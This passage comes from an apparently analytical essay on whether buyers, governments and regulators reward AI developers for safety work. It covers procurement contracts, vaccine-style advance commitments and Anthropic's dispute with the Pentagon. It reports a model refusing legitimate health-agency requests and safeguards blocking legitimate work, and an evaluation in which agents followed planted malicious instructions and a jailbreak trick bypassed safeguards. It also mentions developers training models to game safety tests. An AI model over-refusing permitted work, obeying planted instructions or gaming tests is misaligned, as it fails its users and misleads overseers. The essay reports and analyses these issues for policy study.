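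Banks and hospitals come closest to the 30 keen buyers, because their regulators require them to demand some protections from suppliers. US health privacy law requires a hospital to sign a contract with any supplier that handles patient records, obliging the supplier to protect them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep the right to inspect and audit suppliers of critical computing services. A bank can't easily drop such a demand when budgets are tight, so its promise to pay for compliance is more believable than a promise based on goodwill. But these rules mainly secure private safety, such as confidential records and reliable service. They give a bank little reason to pay for work that makes a model less useful to someone planning an attack on a third party.

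Large software firms build AI models into products of their own, so their taste for safety partly reflects what their customers would notice. They also have engineers who can test a supplier's claims, and the same engineers can move the product to another supplier's model. Start-ups are probably closer to the 70. They have little cash and a short horizon, and a large fine or lawsuit frightens them less because they have few assets to lose. (Those that sell to banks may inherit the banks' requirements.)

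Individual consumers can't inspect anything and seldom negotiate, but they may be worth more to a developer than their subscription fees. The New Republic reports that Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who use its model Claude at home later recommend it at work. A consumer's trust could therefore win the developer a business contract, though these users may be recommending the model for its abilities rather than because they trust the developer.

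### Large buyers and crowds

Replacing the 30 separate keen buyers with one large company that has 30 offices would make the developer's investment riskier, if the chance of payment stayed the same. In either case, the developer must spend 400 in the hope of earning 450, so its break-even probability of payment is about 89 percent. If 30 independent buyers each have a 90 percent chance of paying, the developer can expect about 27 of them to pay, whereas one large buyer with the same chance would pay for everything or nothing.

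A large buyer can raise the 90 percent by negotiating one contract that guarantees a minimum payment, hiring experts to decide what counts as good safety work, and putting up a deposit. Thirty small buyers would need 30 negotiations. Each would also be tempted to wait, since the developer needs only 27 of them and any one buyer can hope that the others will sign. A large buyer also keeps more of the benefit of checking a supplier's work, whereas most of the benefit of a small buyer's checks goes to its competitors.

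A large buyer's size also makes hold-up easier. Once the developer has spent the 400, the large buyer can offer a premium of 11 instead of 25. The developer is better off accepting, because 11 still exceeds the unit cost of 10, but it then recovers only 30 of the 400. A small customer that tried this would lose access to the product. A large buyer's promise is therefore more valuable than those of many small buyers if the large buyer signs before the developer invests, but may be less valuable otherwise.

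Two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Between January and September 2026, its five largest customers together provided about 25 percent, and none provided more than 10 percent. The New Republic reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, "currently" provide about a fifth of its revenue. That is barely possible for 2026, since it would leave about 5 percent for the other three of the top five, and it fits the 2025 figures better.

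A customer with a smaller share of a much larger total still has influence. Anthropic's revenue for the nine months was about $33 billion, and its top five customers paid an average of around $1.7 billion each. If one of them asked Anthropic to add or remove a particular safeguard, Anthropic would probably give that request more weight than the requests of thousands of small firms. Cloud companies may have similar influence, since about half of Anthropic's sales go through Amazon and Google. A cloud company could refuse to list models without an independent audit, and so make a demand on behalf of customers too small to make it themselves.

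Most of these buyers have made few promises. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains. Roughly 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion, came from business customers who pay according to use. The revenue that customers had contracted for but Anthropic had not yet earned stood at about $10.8 billion in June, equal to four months of sales at the first-half rate. (Anthropic's own bills for computing are much harder to cancel.)

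When customers can easily switch developers, their threats to punish careless work are more believable, but they can also leave a careful developer as soon as a rival offers a lower price or a better model. A large buyer with no minimum commitment can leave as easily as a small one, and the developer loses more revenue when it does.

Anthropic has been trying to move business customers to multi-year deals that they can't cancel, with a minimum spend in exchange for a lower price. These would make its income steadier, but they reward volume rather than safety. A customer that must keep paying for three years can't leave if the developer cuts back on safety in the second. To support a safety premium, a contract would need to bind the customer only while the developer meets a stated safety standard.

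In practice, switching may be harder than the contracts imply. In a poll of 500 US executives by the software company Zapier, cited by ITPro, 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. The question was about a sudden loss of service, and a planned move over several months would be easier. Still, the result suggests that many customers who are legally free to leave would accept a moderate fall in safety before doing so.

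### What buyers say and what they choose

Consumer studies give some idea of how many people resemble the 30. For their 2022 article *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between imaginary AI assistants that differed in price and other features. Respondents valued an assistant that could explain itself, but a small extra cost was enough to cancel the appeal. They hardly cared about energy use. An explanation helps the user, while saving energy mostly benefits others, so the result fits the distinction between private and public safety. But neither feature protects against disaster, and the choices involved no real money.

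Labels seem to affect trust more easily than spending. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 people and found that a label made people more willing to use an AI system, especially when the stakes were high, as in medical decisions. The participants didn't have to pay for the label or choose between a labelled product and a cheaper unlabelled one, so we can't take the 25 or the 4 in the example from this study.

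Experiments with real purchases come from older research on privacy. In *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy* (2012), Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch let people buy a DVD from one of two online shops, one of which asked for more sensitive personal data. Almost everybody chose that shop when it was one euro cheaper, and buyers split evenly between the two when prices were equal. Janice Tsai and colleagues had a more hopeful result in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011). They placed privacy ratings next to search results, and people paid about 60 cents, or 4 percent, more for a $15 item from a shop with a good rating. People may have paid more because the ratings made the difference easy to see when they were buying. AI customers would have to pay that kind of premium every month.

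Business customers say they care more about safety. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 US technology decision-makers for its 2024 report *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. When asked why they moved to a new language model, 46 percent named security and safety, 44 percent named price, and 42 percent named performance. The survey combined security and safety into a single answer, so it can't show whether anyone was thinking of harm to people outside their company.

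Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* used a survey of 150 technical leaders to examine what customers had done. Only 11 percent had switched supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo concluded that performance drove these choices. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and a firm could easily require adequate security from every supplier and then pick the most capable one. Safety would then help a developer get shortlisted but would not earn it a premium.

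Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the link is stronger than that. He told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Anthropic's growth is consistent with this, but its models were also among the most capable on sale. His claim also concerns trust and reliability, which benefit the buyer.

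### Cheaper models with poor safety results

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder test because many are cheap and some have done badly in government safety evaluations. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Agents built on the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models used for comparison.

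The evaluation covered both kinds of safety. Even a selfish buyer should care about the first result, because a hijacked agent could send the buyer's passwords to a thief. The second mostly concerns harm to others. Neither problem seems to have stopped people from using such models. The same evaluation noted that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

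Later that year, Malika Aubakirova, Alex Atallah and colleagues published *State of AI*, a study of over 100 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch between models. Many developers on the service chose Chinese open-weight models, whose share of weekly use rose from as little as 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, with an average of about 13 percent over the year. Much of that growth came before the evaluation, and the data end in November 2025, so the study can't show how customers reacted to the evaluation.

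Large companies behaved differently from OpenRouter's customers. Menlo's 2025 edition of *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* reported that the open-weight share of business use fell from 19 percent to 11 percent in a year. Menlo has a financial interest in a rival to these models, but the contrast is plausible because OpenRouter's customers include many small developers and hobbyists, while companies with compliance departments have more to lose. An average across the two groups would not accurately represent either.

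Larger companies could still switch to cheaper models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) described growing resistance among business customers to the cost of AI. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and that some open models were as good. That is one executive's opinion, but a developer that charges more for safety would have to convince customers that it is worth paying for when cheaper models may be as good.

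Choosing an open-weight model doesn't prove indifference to safety, either. A company that runs one on its own servers doesn't have to send confidential data to any AI developer. For a law firm, that could be the safer choice, even if the model would also help a criminal. Private and public safety then conflict, as they did in the dispute over Anthropic's data rules.

### A safeguard that customers did not want

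In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its powerful Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to help it spot new kinds of cyberattack. Most of the benefit would go to potential victims of these attacks, but customers would have to let Anthropic hold their confidential prompts. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company wrote that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

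OpenAI did not follow Anthropic. According to Metz, it offers zero data retention to eligible customers that use its most advanced models. Anthropic's data retention made its product more protective of the public, but worse than OpenAI's in this respect for customers that cared about confidentiality. In the 100-buyer example, these customers would have paid to avoid the safety feature.

Some of them may have left. Anthropic discusses the retention problem among the risk factors in its prospectus, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists it among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter. Revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, which he considered slow by the company's standards. He also mentions customers' dislike of several Anthropic models, a strong new model from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip. With so many causes at once, the revenue figures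 can't show how much business the retention rule cost. (The prospectus also warns that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could make customers delay or forgo purchases, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes.)

In November Anthropic released an early version of an alternative developed with more than 100 customers, including investment banks, law firms, large technology companies and start-ups. Business customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic receives an alert but, according to Metz, can't see the related data.

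This preserves much of the original safeguard. If a bank's employee or a stolen password is behind an attack, the bank has strong reason to act on the alert. The new system looks weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the customer gets the warning and Anthropic can't read the evidence. Customers with bargaining power negotiated the change, and the people the original rule would have protected had no part in it.

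Anthropic also competed by interrupting its customers less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released new models in September, it said safeguards would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer interventions for cybersecurity. OpenAI, by contrast, warned that the safeguards on its new model might stop legitimate work. Fewer interventions may just mean fewer false alarms, which would benefit everyone. But customers notice when a safeguard blocks their legitimate requests and can't see the attacks it prevents on other people, so the developer has a commercial reason to loosen a safeguard even when the public would be better off with the stricter version and its extra false alarms.

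## Procurement contracts and government buyers

Anthropic's customers could negotiate away its data rule partly because nobody had promised to pay the company to keep it. A procurement contract can make such a promise legally binding before the developer spends anything. Governments seem well suited to sign these contracts, since they buy on the public's behalf and could pay for public safety that a private customer would ignore. But they also write the laws that govern their own contracts, which gives them ways to avoid their obligations that other buyers lack.

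### How a contract can bind the buyer

The simplest arrangement is to make safety a condition of bidding, but this gives a developer that meets the standard only a chance of winning. Suppose three developers meet it and are equally likely to get the contract. Each must spend 10 on safety before it knows the result, so the contract has to bring the winner a profit of at least 30, before subtracting safety spending, for the effort to be worthwhile. The buyer has little reason to waive the condition until the most capable product fails to meet it. The buyer will then be tempted to do so, and if it does, the developers that met the condition will have spent their money for nothing.

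A multi-year purchase guarantee gives the winner more security because the buyer commits to a minimum quantity and owes the money even if it later finds a cheaper supplier. Escrow gives still more security because the buyer deposits the money with a third party, which releases it when the developer has met the agreed terms. In the worked example, the buyer could save 15 by defaulting. Once that 15 is in escrow, the buyer can recover it only by showing that the work fell short.

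Somebody then has to decide whether the work was good enough. If an independent examiner does so, the buyer can pay on certified delivery, but the examiner will make mistakes. Call the chance that careful work passes a, and the chance that careless work passes b. A careful developer expects aR − C and a careless one expects bR, so the developer does the work only if

(a − b) × R ≥ C

If care costs a developer 10 and the reward is 15, the reward covers that cost only if the pass rate for careful work exceeds the pass rate for careless work by at least two thirds, or about 67 percentage points. An examiner who passes 95 percent of careful work and 20 percent of careless work meets this threshold, with a gap of 75 points. If the rates are 90 and 30 percent, the gap is only 60 points, and the buyer would have to raise the reward to about 16.7.

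Payment on delivery also leaves the supplier to finance the work. In 2004 the US government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The company missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006. The arrangement protected taxpayers from paying for an undelivered vaccine, but a small AI developer might not want to risk financing work that the government never pays for.

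### What a government can take back

US federal contracts normally let the government "terminate for convenience", or end the contract because it no longer wants the goods, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The supplier recovers the cost of the work it has done and usually some profit on it, but not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. A private buyer that cancelled the contract would often owe that profit too.

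Suppliers can't reliably negotiate away the government's right to end a contract for its own convenience. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), a federal court read the termination clause into a contract that had left it out. A court tried to narrow this right in *Torncello v. United States* (1982), but since *Krygoski Construction v. United States* (1996), a supplier challenging a termination has generally had to show that officials acted in bad faith or abused their discretion, which is hard to prove.

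Suppose a developer spends 10 on safety at the start of a contract that pays 5 a year for three years. The first payment is certain, and after that the government continues each year with probability c. The developer breaks even if

5 + 5c + 5c² ≥ 10

so c has to be at least 62 percent. At 50 percent the developer expects only 8.75 and doesn't invest. A termination settlement would help if the developer could charge its safety work to the contract. Tests that it built for one agency might qualify, but general work that makes a model safer for every customer mostly would not.

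Officials also can't promise money that Congress has not provided. They can sign multi-year contracts, usually for up to five years, with a cancellation payment agreed in advance. In the example, a payment of about 1.7 would be enough for the developer to invest when the chance of renewal is 50 percent. But many AI contracts guarantee far less than their headline value. A contract for "up to" $200 million sets a ceiling, and the supplier earns most of the money only if the agency places orders.

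Governments have good reasons to hold these powers. They shouldn't have to keep buying ammunition after a war ends, for example. But a developer deciding whether to invest in safety has to account for the government's right to change its mind.

### The advance market commitment

An advance market commitment is a binding pledge to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to top up its price, if the product meets a set standard. It is the strongest of these arrangements because sponsors commit the money before they know which firm will earn it. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster argued for such pledges in *Strong Medicine* (2004), a book about vaccines for poor countries.

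Companies had two reasons to neglect those vaccines. Poor countries could pay very little, and once a company had paid for research and a factory, the agencies buying vaccines for these countries could push the price down towards the cost of production. The second reason is the hold-up problem, which resembles Kydland and Prescott's patent example.

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The scheme worked as follows:

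1. The donors signed binding agreements, and the World Bank guaranteed that the money would arrive on schedule.
2. Experts at the World Health Organization described the vaccine they wanted. For example, it had to cover the strains behind at least 60 percent of serious pneumococcal disease in the target region. An independent committee decided which products qualified.
3. Companies signed ten-year supply contracts at a price of no more than $3.50 a dose.
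4. Each company received a share of the $1.5 billion that matched its share of a target of 200 million doses a year. The money reached it as an extra $3.50 a dose until its share ran out.

A company that promised 30 million doses a year secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, enough to top up the price of about 64 million doses. The price cap also bound the company, which couldn't raise the price once countries depended on its vaccine.

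In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that three vaccines had qualified and that more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Poor countries also caught up with global coverage several years faster than they did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such pledge. The pledge may have sped up adoption, but the vaccines also differed in other ways.

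The evidence that the pledge produced new research is weaker. The Boston Consulting Group's 2015 evaluation for Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, found that the pledge had helped speed up the vaccine's introduction, but found much less evidence that it had sped up development. GSK and Pfizer, the first two suppliers, already had vaccines at a late stage when the scheme began. Médecins Sans Frontières complained that donors were overpaying two rich companies for products that already existed. The pledge may still have persuaded the companies to build enough capacity for poor countries, which is also an investment a buyer could exploit. But the pneumococcal case provides little evidence about whether a pledge can lead companies to invent something nobody yet knows how to make.

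### Pledging to pay for safe AI

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, suggests that the US government promise chipmakers access to restricted export markets if they build approved security features into their chips. The reward would be permission to sell, so a later government could withdraw it more easily than money in escrow.

A pledge to pay for a "safe" AI model would be much harder to write than a pledge to pay for a vaccine. Doctors can compare infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, but a few years without a disaster are weak evidence that a model is safe, and waiting for stronger evidence would delay payment. The sponsor could pay for good test results instead, but developers would then train their models to do well on those tests. A standard written for chatbots could also miss dangers that appear when models operate computers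 on their own.

Loose wording doesn't solve this, because if the contract requires only "adequate" safeguards, the sponsor can refuse to pay by raising the standard after the work is done. Exact wording lets the developer collect for meeting only the letter of the standard. Either problem narrows the gap between a and b in the certification formula, and if the gap reaches zero, no reward is large enough.

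The vaccine scheme had another safeguard that would be hard to copy for AI. It paid only for doses that countries asked for, so donors would not have spent much on a vaccine that met the specification but that nobody wanted. AI customers have no selfish reason to ask for public safety, so a sponsor couldn't use their demand to judge whether the work was valuable and would have to rely entirely on the examiner.

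A narrower pledge could avoid some of these difficulties. Sponsors could pay for a tool that detects a stated share of attacks by AI agents without exceeding a set rate of false alarms, and an independent laboratory could test it on attacks the developer has never seen. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a fixed prize or a payment per protected system would make more sense than a top-up on each copy. The pledge would reward one useful component of safety, but a developer could still combine the tool with a dangerous model.

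### US rules for buying AI

The US government has had a simpler option, requiring safety work from everyone who sells it AI, but its rules have changed too quickly to offer developers much of a guarantee. In October 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, published *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It told agencies to obtain information about how suppliers had trained and tested their systems. For AI that could affect people's rights or safety, it also told agencies to require testing, monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents in their contracts.

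These requirements applied to new solicitations from late March 2025. President Trump had already taken office and ordered OMB to revise them, and on 3 April OMB replaced them with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Any developer that had prepared for the 2024 rules saw them in force for less than two weeks.

OMB's replacement policy kept more of the older rules than its title implies. Agencies still had to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, a category that includes much of what the older rules covered, but OMB put more weight on speed, American products and avoiding dependence on one supplier. Developers therefore kept much of the value of their investment in ordinary testing but lost some of the value of paperwork tailored to the old categories.

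In July 2025, Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and in December OMB explained how to write this requirement into contracts. A supplier that broke the terms could have to pay for the removal of its product. This strong penalty shows that procurement can put real pressure on developers, but a later president could define neutrality differently and attach the same penalty to the new definition.

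The rules of 2026 went further in limiting what suppliers may refuse. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, published a draft clause that would let agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose and bar the AI from refusing their requests because of the supplier's policies. OMB's 2024 and 2025 purchasing rules exempt national security systems, so neither governed the most sensitive military purchases. Within about 18 months, federal buyers had moved from asking developers for evidence of caution to objecting to some forms of it.

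### The xAI contract

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. On 8 July it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X. Six days later the Pentagon announced that xAI, Google and Anthropic would each receive a contract worth up to $200 million, like the one it had already given OpenAI.

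Officials had probably chosen the companies before July, so the timing doesn't prove that they saw the posts and dismissed them. But even a very public failure was not enough to delay the announcement. Anthropic's and xAI's contracts also had the same ceiling, although Anthropic had more than twice xAI's score in that month's AI Safety Index. The more careful firm could still have received more in actual orders.

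GSA seems to have reacted at first to Grok's July posts by dropping a planned agreement with xAI, according to *xAI Was About to Land a Major Government Contract. Then Grok Praised Hitler* (WIRED, 2025). WIRED later reported that the White House had told GSA to make Grok available again, and in September the agency announced a deal that offered it to federal agencies for 42 cents each. In January 2026, during another scandal over Grok's sexualised images of real people, Hegseth said that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight companies, including xAI but not Anthropic, in classified systems (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

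The GSA episode suggests that civil servants may want to penalise a careless supplier but can't promise that the penalty will last. A fixed-length contract ban with published grounds for lifting it would have been harder to reverse quietly.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic had invested a good deal in serving the military. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Officials vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. Its July 2025 contract was for two years.

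Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited the Pentagon from using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

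Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

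On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

On 3 March Hegseth issued formal designations against Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of the US military code deals with adversaries who might sabotage sensitive military systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has broader wording, which became the centre of the litigation. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed.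 Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review designations under the 2018 Act.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Request to pause the designation | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
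| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |

### The case for each side

The Pentagon argued that a supplier's limits could make a system unreliable in the middle of an operation. Michael cited as warning signs that Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the latter episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed letting commanders call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction.

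Having to phone a supplier during combat is an obvious weakness. An elected government can also reasonably object when a company decides which lawful military actions its product will support. Once other systems depended on Claude, the Pentagon could find it hard to replace quickly, and the supplier could use that dependence to demand better terms.

Anthropic answered that its restrictions were only written terms. The company had no technical means to enforce them, could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model it had already delivered. The Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new model before approving it. The refusals at the health agency came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. Before the orders of 27 February, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had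 used Claude in the disputed operation.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco largely agreed with Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and applied Section 3252 beyond its meaning. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the announcements of 27 February, and by August its lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Officials had also kept negotiating with the company and later discussed working with it on Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

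Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. When she first blocked the measures in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The Pentagon did not wind down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. A normal termination would have ended Anthropic's contract without labelling the company a security threat.

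The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the 2018 Act covers any person who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the majority's view that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges accepted that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, but said that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would shape through training. They also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not to punish it for its opinions.

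Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the Act covers deceptive and subversive conduct. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced it would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reliability argument applies better to how Anthropic trains its models than to its contract terms. Training can make a model refuse a request at a bad moment, and no test will find every such case. But a written ban on mass surveillance can't make software stop working if the supplier can't see how the customer uses it. Signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed the danger either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted the government's concern that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model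 regardless of the contract's terms.

In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks how far the majority's reasoning could extend. A logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying, could also interrupt a military operation.

### After the appeal ruling

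On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full-court rehearings are rare, but the disagreement with the California court improves Anthropic's chances. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), predicts that the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

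On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The limits he described are much broader than the two in the court record, and he cited no contract language to support his claim.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to cut off all business between Anthropic and military contractors. It is unclear how far the Pentagon's own ban reaches. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) noted in October that the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs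 to apply its ban broadly, and that some of its instructions to contractors may exceed what the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) allows.

### The cost of displeasing a large buyer

The contract was small for Anthropic. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years, the average of about $100 million a year would have been less than 1 percent of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course to earn as of February 2026. The orders threatened far more revenue because they also affected other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the orders could eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients tied to the Pentagon, and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract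 switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Those billions are Anthropic's own estimate. Lin's injunction limited the damage, and the company's sales grew quickly through the spring. (Claude also gained consumers after the dispute, and the government briefly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June, so revenue alone can't isolate the effect of the designations.)

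In the worked example, the worst outcome for a developer was to spend 10 and receive nothing. A government can make it worse than that. If there is a chance z that the buyer imposes a loss K on a developer whose safety measures it dislikes, the developer needs

p × R − z × K ≥ C

With the usual cost of 10 and reward of 15, even a 5 percent chance of losing 40 raises the break-even probability of payment from 67 to 80 percent. A purchase guarantee or escrow would not remove this risk, because the loss comes from outside the contract. The developer would also need protection against retaliation, such as advance notice and a court that can act quickly. A court in San Francisco gave Anthropic that protection, but judges in Washington denied it in April, ruling that the harm to one company mattered less than the military's needs during a war.

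The dispute is a poor test of whether governments reward safety in general, because the Pentagon never promised to pay for Anthropic's restrictions. It accepted them for a time, and Anthropic invested in clearances and a special model during that time. The Pentagon demanded different terms after much of that investment was complete, which resembles hold-up. But accepting a restriction under one contract doesn't commit a buyer to accept it in the next, and Anthropic had no agreement requiring the Pentagon to do so.

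### Why testing is easier to sell than restrictions

The Pentagon benefits from testing because it learns how often Claude makes mistakes. A usage restriction, by contrast, stops the buyer from doing something, often to protect people outside the sale. In the worked example, the buyer gained 20 from the safety work. A buyer's gain from a restriction can be negative, in which case it has no reason to sign a contract that rewards the restriction.

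Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was partly based on concerns about reliability. Commanders don't want weapons that attack the wrong target, so Anthropic and the Pentagon could in principle have replaced the ban with a test. They could have agreed on a maximum error rate, let the Pentagon run the trials, and ended the restriction once a model passed. That would have left the final decision with the military while keeping unready models out of use.

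Testing would not have settled the disagreement over surveillance, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective. The people under surveillance take no part in contract negotiations. Congress could protect them by changing which surveillance is lawful. A supplier that tries to protect them through its terms of service is asking the buyer to give up a power that the law may allow.

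Safeguards trained into a model fall between testing and contractual restrictions. A model that refuses to help make biological weapons protects the public but can also obstruct a government scientist working on a vaccine. The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals at the health agency as evidence of risk even though Anthropic had dealt with them. A developer that wants government customers therefore has reason to build them a less restrictive model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and to agree in advance on who can change the model's safeguards and how quickly.

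## Why regulators find it hard to keep promises to careful firms

A regulator can reward a careful developer with lighter oversight, quicker approval, or rules that make careless rivals do the same safety work and so lose their cost advantage. Few of these promises are contracts, and a legislature can usually change a law without owing anything to the firms that relied on it. The promise can fail because the regulator excuses firms that did nothing or demands more from firms that did well, or because a government cancels the policy.

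### Leniency for firms that did not prepare

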